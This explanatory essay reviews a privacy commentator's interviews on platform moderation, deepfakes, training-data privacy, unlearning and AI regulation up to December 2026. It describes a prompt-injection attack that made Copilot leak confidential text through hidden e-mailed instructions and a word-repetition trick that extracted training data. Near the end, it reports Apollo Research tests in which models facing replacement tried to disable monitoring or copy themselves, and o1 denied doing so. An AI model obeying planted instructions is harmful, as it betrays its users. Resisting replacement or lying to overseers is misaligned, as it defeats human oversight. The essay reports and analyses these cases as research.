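Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ is how well the note suits the rater's political outlook. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal to people of different outlooks, and X generally publishes a note only when this reaches about 0.4. A note that only one side likes gets a high *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ and a low *i*ₙ, so only raters see it. This guards against the bias Zuckerberg complained of, but it is slow and fails on the most divisive claims. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that reposts on X fell by about 46 percent after a note appeared, with much less benefit when the note came late. Jones was fair to describe the evidence as "mixed".

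Salvaggio expected a backlash against Meta within a couple of months. Its revenue and number of daily users went on growing through 2025.

### Victims and fraud

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice recording that shows a person doing or saying something they didn't. Jones didn't discuss deepfakes at any length in these episodes. In the Meta episode she spoke of ten years of fake content, impersonation and "attacks against groups and women", and events since then fit that description.

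Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's network X, is the clearest case. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that the scandal began in late 2025, when users replied to photographs of women asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't say how many began as photographs of real people. In January 2026 X first limited the feature to paying customers and then said it would block such edits of real people.

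The harm clearly doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Everyone could see that the pictures of these women were fake, but they were humiliating anyway, so fact-checking would not have helped. UN News (2026) reports that deepfake abuse can lead to so-called honour crimes, and cites research in which more than half of American victims had contemplated suicide, though such research may overrepresent the worst-affected victims.

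In Altitude Accelerator's *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, from April 2024, Jones said that language models were bringing "more sophisticated phishing attacks", meaning messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords. Her guest, the privacy specialist Saima Fancy, described an e-mail with a bank's exact colours and logo. Criminals sent such e-mails long before ChatGPT, but language models make it easier to add personal details. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test e-mails to 101 people, and 54 percent of recipients clicked the link in messages that AI had researched and written. The share was the same for messages by human experts and 12 percent for generic messages. Deepfakes can make such fraud much larger. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

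### Elections

The evidence that deepfakes change votes is weak. McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025) describes the many deepfakes in Canada's 2025 election, including fake headlines and videos of politicians such as Mark Carney, many of which promoted scams. They spread on Facebook, where more than half of Canadians still got political information even though Meta had blocked Canadian news. This does not show whether anyone voted differently. Researchers at Concordia University ran a simulated campaign and concluded, in an article carried by HipHopCanada, that generative AI is "not quite going to break elections" but will probably make them weirder. Their results are preliminary, and a simulation can't measure real votes.

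Some researchers think the fears were exaggerated from the start. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that false stories were already plentiful and that their reach depends on how many people want them, so making more of them, or making them look better, would change little. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive. For the other half, they thought someone could have achieved a similar effect cheaply without AI.

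This is persuasive about fake videos but less so about chatbots that argue. In *Persuading voters using human-AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people discuss candidates with a chatbot that took a side. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which most voters might not do, and a change in people's attitudes may not change their vote. But the chatbots persuaded mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of it false, so the ordinary model errors that Jones asked Zhao about could matter more in an election than a faked video.

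Salvaggio also suggested to Jones that people surrounded by fakes may find it easy to dismiss whatever they dislike. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal fake regained some support among people who had read about it, but not among those who had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was still rare.

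## Personal data, transparency and the call for guardrails

Privacy law might help someone whose medical photograph or home address ends up in a training set, while copyright rarely does. Privacy is Jones's field, and she treats personal data in AI partly as a security problem, because outsiders may get hold of it, and partly as a question of rights, because the company may have had no right to use it. For example, a developer could secure a model perfectly and still have trained it on posts that people wrote for their friends.

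Her May 2024 article *Will LLM Adoption Demand More Stringent Data Security Measures?* opens by observing that language models have changed how people communicate, do research and work. She had opened the April 2024 episode with Saima Fancy in nearly the same words, so the article probably grew out of that conversation. Jones moved almost at once from data breaches to surveillance in the episode, according to Altitude Accelerator's transcript. The United States had just renewed Section 702 of its foreign intelligence law, which she said undermined privacy rights and civil liberties and gave permission to spy on American citizens without a warrant. The law allows agencies to target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect Americans' messages in the process and can search them. An earlier interviewee had told her that language models would make such collections much easier to sort through.

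She made a similar argument in Altitude Accelerator's *Preserving Privacy In The Surveillance Economy with Andy Yen, CEO of Proton*, recorded in 2023. She told Yen that people don't realise "how much information they're giving away", and mentioned police cameras on poles and number-plate readers that record people without their consent. Better security wouldn't stop this recording, because it doesn't require a breach.

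### How personal data gets out

In a 2024 episode on AI security, Jones asked David Danks about private information that developers scrape and information that people type into prompts. The other guest, Zhuo Li, added leaks from systems that companies build for themselves. These three privacy risks need different remedies.

In 2022, an American artist who goes by the name Lapine searched the LAION collection, which was built by scraping the web, and found photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013. She had signed a form allowing their use only in her medical file. Deleting LAION's links wouldn't remove the photographs from the web or from a model already trained on them.

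Text models can also repeat scraped text from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of it copied exactly from the training data, including a real person's e-mail signature and phone number. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI then blocked the trick. Jones was also right to worry that scraping could expose passwords. Lasso Security, a vendor, cites a February 2025 finding of nearly 12,000 working keys and passwords in one training dataset.

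Fancy's example of typed-in data was people pasting their clinical notes into a chatbot for a summary. The usual workplace example is Samsung. Its employees accidentally leaked company information this way, according to a Microsoft brochure for its own security products. Fancy said that whatever people type has "gone into the ether" and will train models, which is too sweeping. A prompt doesn't immediately change the model; the company stores the text and may train on it later, depending on the settings and the contract. OpenAI, for example, may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' chats.

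Jones asked Danks whether Microsoft was absorbing what office workers say in Teams. He answered that corporate lawyers know how to forbid this in a contract, if they think to ask. That is reassuring for a university or a bank, but a private user has no lawyer and accepts the default. Jones gave the example of LinkedIn, which in 2024 switched on a setting that let it train generative models on members' data. She called this a "negative option", a term for selling people something unless they refuse it.

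Some leaks from a company's own system have ordinary causes. In 2025 two researchers got into McDonald's hiring chatbot by guessing the password "123456", and could have read applicants' names, contact details and chats. Other leaks are peculiar to language models. The same year, the security company Aim Labs showed that an outsider could extract confidential text from Microsoft's Copilot by e-mailing hidden instructions to one of its users. If the user later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions and put the text into a web address that the attacker controlled. Microsoft fixed the fault and knew of no victims. Such attacks work because the model has trouble telling the user's instructions from a stranger's, so changing a password doesn't prevent them.

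Danks thought people overlooked another danger. In Altitude Accelerator's transcript, he points out that a company's secrets were once fairly safe if they were scattered across a million pages of public documents, because nobody would read them all, but a language model can. Individuals face a similar risk. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models people's Reddit comments and asked them to guess details such as where the writer lived, and GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. Encryption and deletion requests do little to prevent this, since the comments are public and the model infers the rest.

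### Why a model can't simply forget

Data is hard to delete even before anyone trains a model on it. Fancy told Jones that companies often have copies on developers' laptops and in several clouds, and don't always know where their data is. Jones apparently asked how anyone can enforce a law when systems can't comply with it, though the transcript sometimes mixes up the speakers.

Training makes it much harder. At each step the software changes the model's internal numbers like this:

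θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − *s* · ∇J(*x*ₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's numbers before the step, *x*ₜ the text it is learning from, J its error on that text and *s* the size of the step. The correction depends on θₜ, which depends on every earlier text. If somebody's posts came up at step 1,000, every later correction would have been slightly different without them, so their influence isn't in a separate part of the model that could be removed.

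The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, therefore says the only real recourse is to delete the model and train a new one. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Raconteur that companies are "not going to do that" and don't even know which data they used. She is probably right about the largest models, which are expensive to train, but regulators have forced smaller companies to delete theirs. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition software it had built from users' pictures.

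To reduce retraining, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A deletion request then means retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a poor way to build a large language model.

The other approach is to train a finished model to stop giving certain answers. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models that were also trained to stay useful still kept about 21 percent of what they were supposed to forget. When the team shrank the models by rounding their internal numbers, as people often do to cut running costs, the figure rose to 83 percent. The training had changed those numbers only slightly, and rounding erased most of the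 changes.

Developers can also filter what a chatbot writes. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained that it falsely called him a criminal. Such a filter does not change the model, and it also prevents the chatbot from writing about other people named Brian Hood.

### What she asks for

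Jones's demands are scattered through the interviews and seldom precise, but the clearest is for people to control their personal data. In the Fancy episode she spoke of "giving people control over their information" and letting them delete everything, and her complaint about LinkedIn implies that companies should ask before using members' data. She doesn't want to lock data away altogether. Texas State University's *Can AI and automation be humanized?* introduces an interview with her about giving people more control while making data more accessible and usable.

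She has said less about disclosure of training data. She comes closest in the AI security episode, where she lists signs that governments are catching up. The transcript has her adding "even as bombs", but she probably said "BOMs", short for bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software and, for AI, can include the datasets. But consent requires disclosure, because people can't refuse a use they don't know about. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), a white paper from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends both, saying that companies should collect data only from people who opt in and should account for their datasets from beginning to end. It also suggests intermediaries to handle permissions on people's behalf.

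Jones asked Fancy what Google and Meta had paid for breaking privacy laws, and complained that they carried on after the laws came in. She wants governments to adopt rules that match across borders. She told Danks that compliance would otherwise become "increasingly complicated" because a new technology never stays in one country.

Her complaints about government are sharper in the interview with Ben Zhao. In Altitude Accelerator's transcript, she says that regulators "tend to lag behind technology" and so end up playing whack-a-mole. She later says that "we're not seeing the guardrail", and she had good grounds for saying so. In autumn 2024 she had named three measures to Danks: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. By the time she spoke to Zhao in 2025, the Canadian bill had died with the parliamentary session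 and President Trump had revoked the order.

She also told Zhao that she hoped other countries would adopt Australia's age limit for social media if the results were good. The limit took effect in December 2025 and bars children under 16 from holding accounts. Denmark and Malaysia announced their own limits before anyone could know whether Australia's had helped. The policy is an odd one for a privacy advocate to favor, because a site that must keep out children has to check everyone's age. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, admitted that hackers may have obtained identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age.

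### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers say what they trained on. Since August 2025, anyone releasing a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to publish a summary of its training data, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. Developers of older models have until August 2027. On the Commission's form, developers must list the main public datasets, state whether they used their own customers' data, and name the web domains that supplied the most material, generally the top 10 percent. An artist's small website or a personal blog will probably not be among those domains, and people can't tell from the summary whether they are in the data.

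European law does not always require consent either. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Meta did this in May 2025, when it began training on Europeans' public posts and gave them a form to object. A court in Cologne refused to stop it.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Developers must post a summary of their training data that covers, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes personal information. The last item seems like what Jones would want, but the law uses the definition of personal information in the state's privacy act, which excludes much of what people have made public themselves. A developer might therefore be able to answer "no" about a great deal of scraped material. The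 law also sets no penalty of its own.

Canada's privacy regulators jointly published principles for generative AI in December 2023. The principles say developers should have legal authority for using personal data, which usually means valid consent. Developers should also explain what they use and why, collect no more than they need, and let people see and correct their information. The regulators added that putting personal information online doesn't make it free for anyone to use. This matches Jones's position better than the European or Californian rules do, but the principles only interpret existing laws. Under the main federal privacy law, which dates from 2000, the Privacy Commissioner can't fine a company.

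The government's proposed replacement, introduced on 15 June 2026, would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and create a new regulator, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) lists penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) lists $25 million or 5 percent. The higher amounts are probably for the most serious offences, as they were in the previous bill. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* reports that companies would have to explain significant automated decisions, but that the bill has nothing equivalent to the abandoned AI act.

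Parliament broke for the summer without debating the bill, and the law professor Michael Geist expects it to take effect only around 2030. Canada therefore ends 2026 with no general AI law and a privacy law that predates Facebook. OpenMedia's campaign letter, *Fix Bill C-36*, welcomes the stronger rights to consent and deletion but objects that a commission reporting to the AI minister, rather than the independent Privacy Commissioner, would enforce them. The objection is reasonable, since the same minister is supposed to attract AI investment. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains that the commission would also enforce a separate bill on online harms and children's safety.

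Better enforcement would still leave a problem with consent itself. People usually agree to one use of their data, and Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) questions whether anyone can meaningfully agree to everything a generative model might do with it. One person's consent also affects others. Stanford HAI notes that models may memorise details of people's family and friends, who weren't asked. Duncan and Wong, in *Data rights will not save democracy*, similarly criticised the previous Canadian bill for protecting individuals but ignoring harms to whole communities. Jones's emphasis on individual control is open to the same criticism.

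### The developers' reply

Developers say that the choice and preparation of training data in large part determine how good a model is, so disclosure would hand their work to competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 on these grounds in December 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its secrets too vaguely to show that the law would expose them. A list of sources reveals much less than the filtering methods or the data itself. Some developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data behind its OLMo models, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus have documented theirs. These projects show that full disclosure is possible, but they are non-profit and their models are weaker than the best commercial ones, so they don't show that a company could disclose everything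 without harming its business.

When Fancy said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT too early in order to collect data, Jones replied with another of the developers' arguments, that ChatGPT might not have become accurate otherwise, and called it "a chicken and egg thing". Fancy thought OpenAI could have bought data lawfully and tested for longer. That would have been slower and more expensive, and OpenAI might have lost its lead.

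The evidence on innovation partly supports the developers. Notes to a podcast by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, with the technology executive Jim Balsillie, call the choice between privacy regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. But Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that after Europe's privacy law took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps, though probably not all, may have depended on data they should never have had. Jones told Fancy that a small company trying to do the right thing could break a rule by accident and have to close, which would give more power to the large ones. However, summarising training data costs far less than redesigning an app around consent, so the study is stronger evidence against strict consent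 rules than against disclosure.

Yen, whose company charges for privacy, argued that the market already favored apps funded by advertising and personal data. In 2023, an app funded by subscriptions could owe Apple 30 percent of its revenue, while an app funded by advertising owed Apple nothing on its advertising income.

### Who is losing control

In the Zhao interview, Jones mentioned AI models that had deceived their makers in tests and pursued their own goals. She asked whether people were heading for an "eventual loss of human control", and what politics was doing to bring it about. Zhao said he didn't expect that. The models have no intelligence or intentions, he said, and what people call lying is just a "backup output" that appears when someone has told the model its main answer is wrong. He argued that the control people are giving up is going "towards money", as governments sacrifice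 artists, the news media and truth for the promise of tax revenue, and power moves to technology companies with enormous resources.

His explanation of the lying doesn't fit the experiments Jones probably had in mind. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave several models a goal and let them find documents saying that their developers planned to replace them or change what they did. Some tried to switch off the monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and some wrote out the plan beforehand. OpenAI's o1 usually kept denying what it had done when researchers questioned it. Apollo had designed the situations to elicit this behavior, so the tests are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. But a system that disables its monitoring is a problem whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

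Zhao is more convincing when he tells Jones that companies threaten to leave countries that regulate them, which would deprive those countries of tax revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI stayed in the EU after the law passed.
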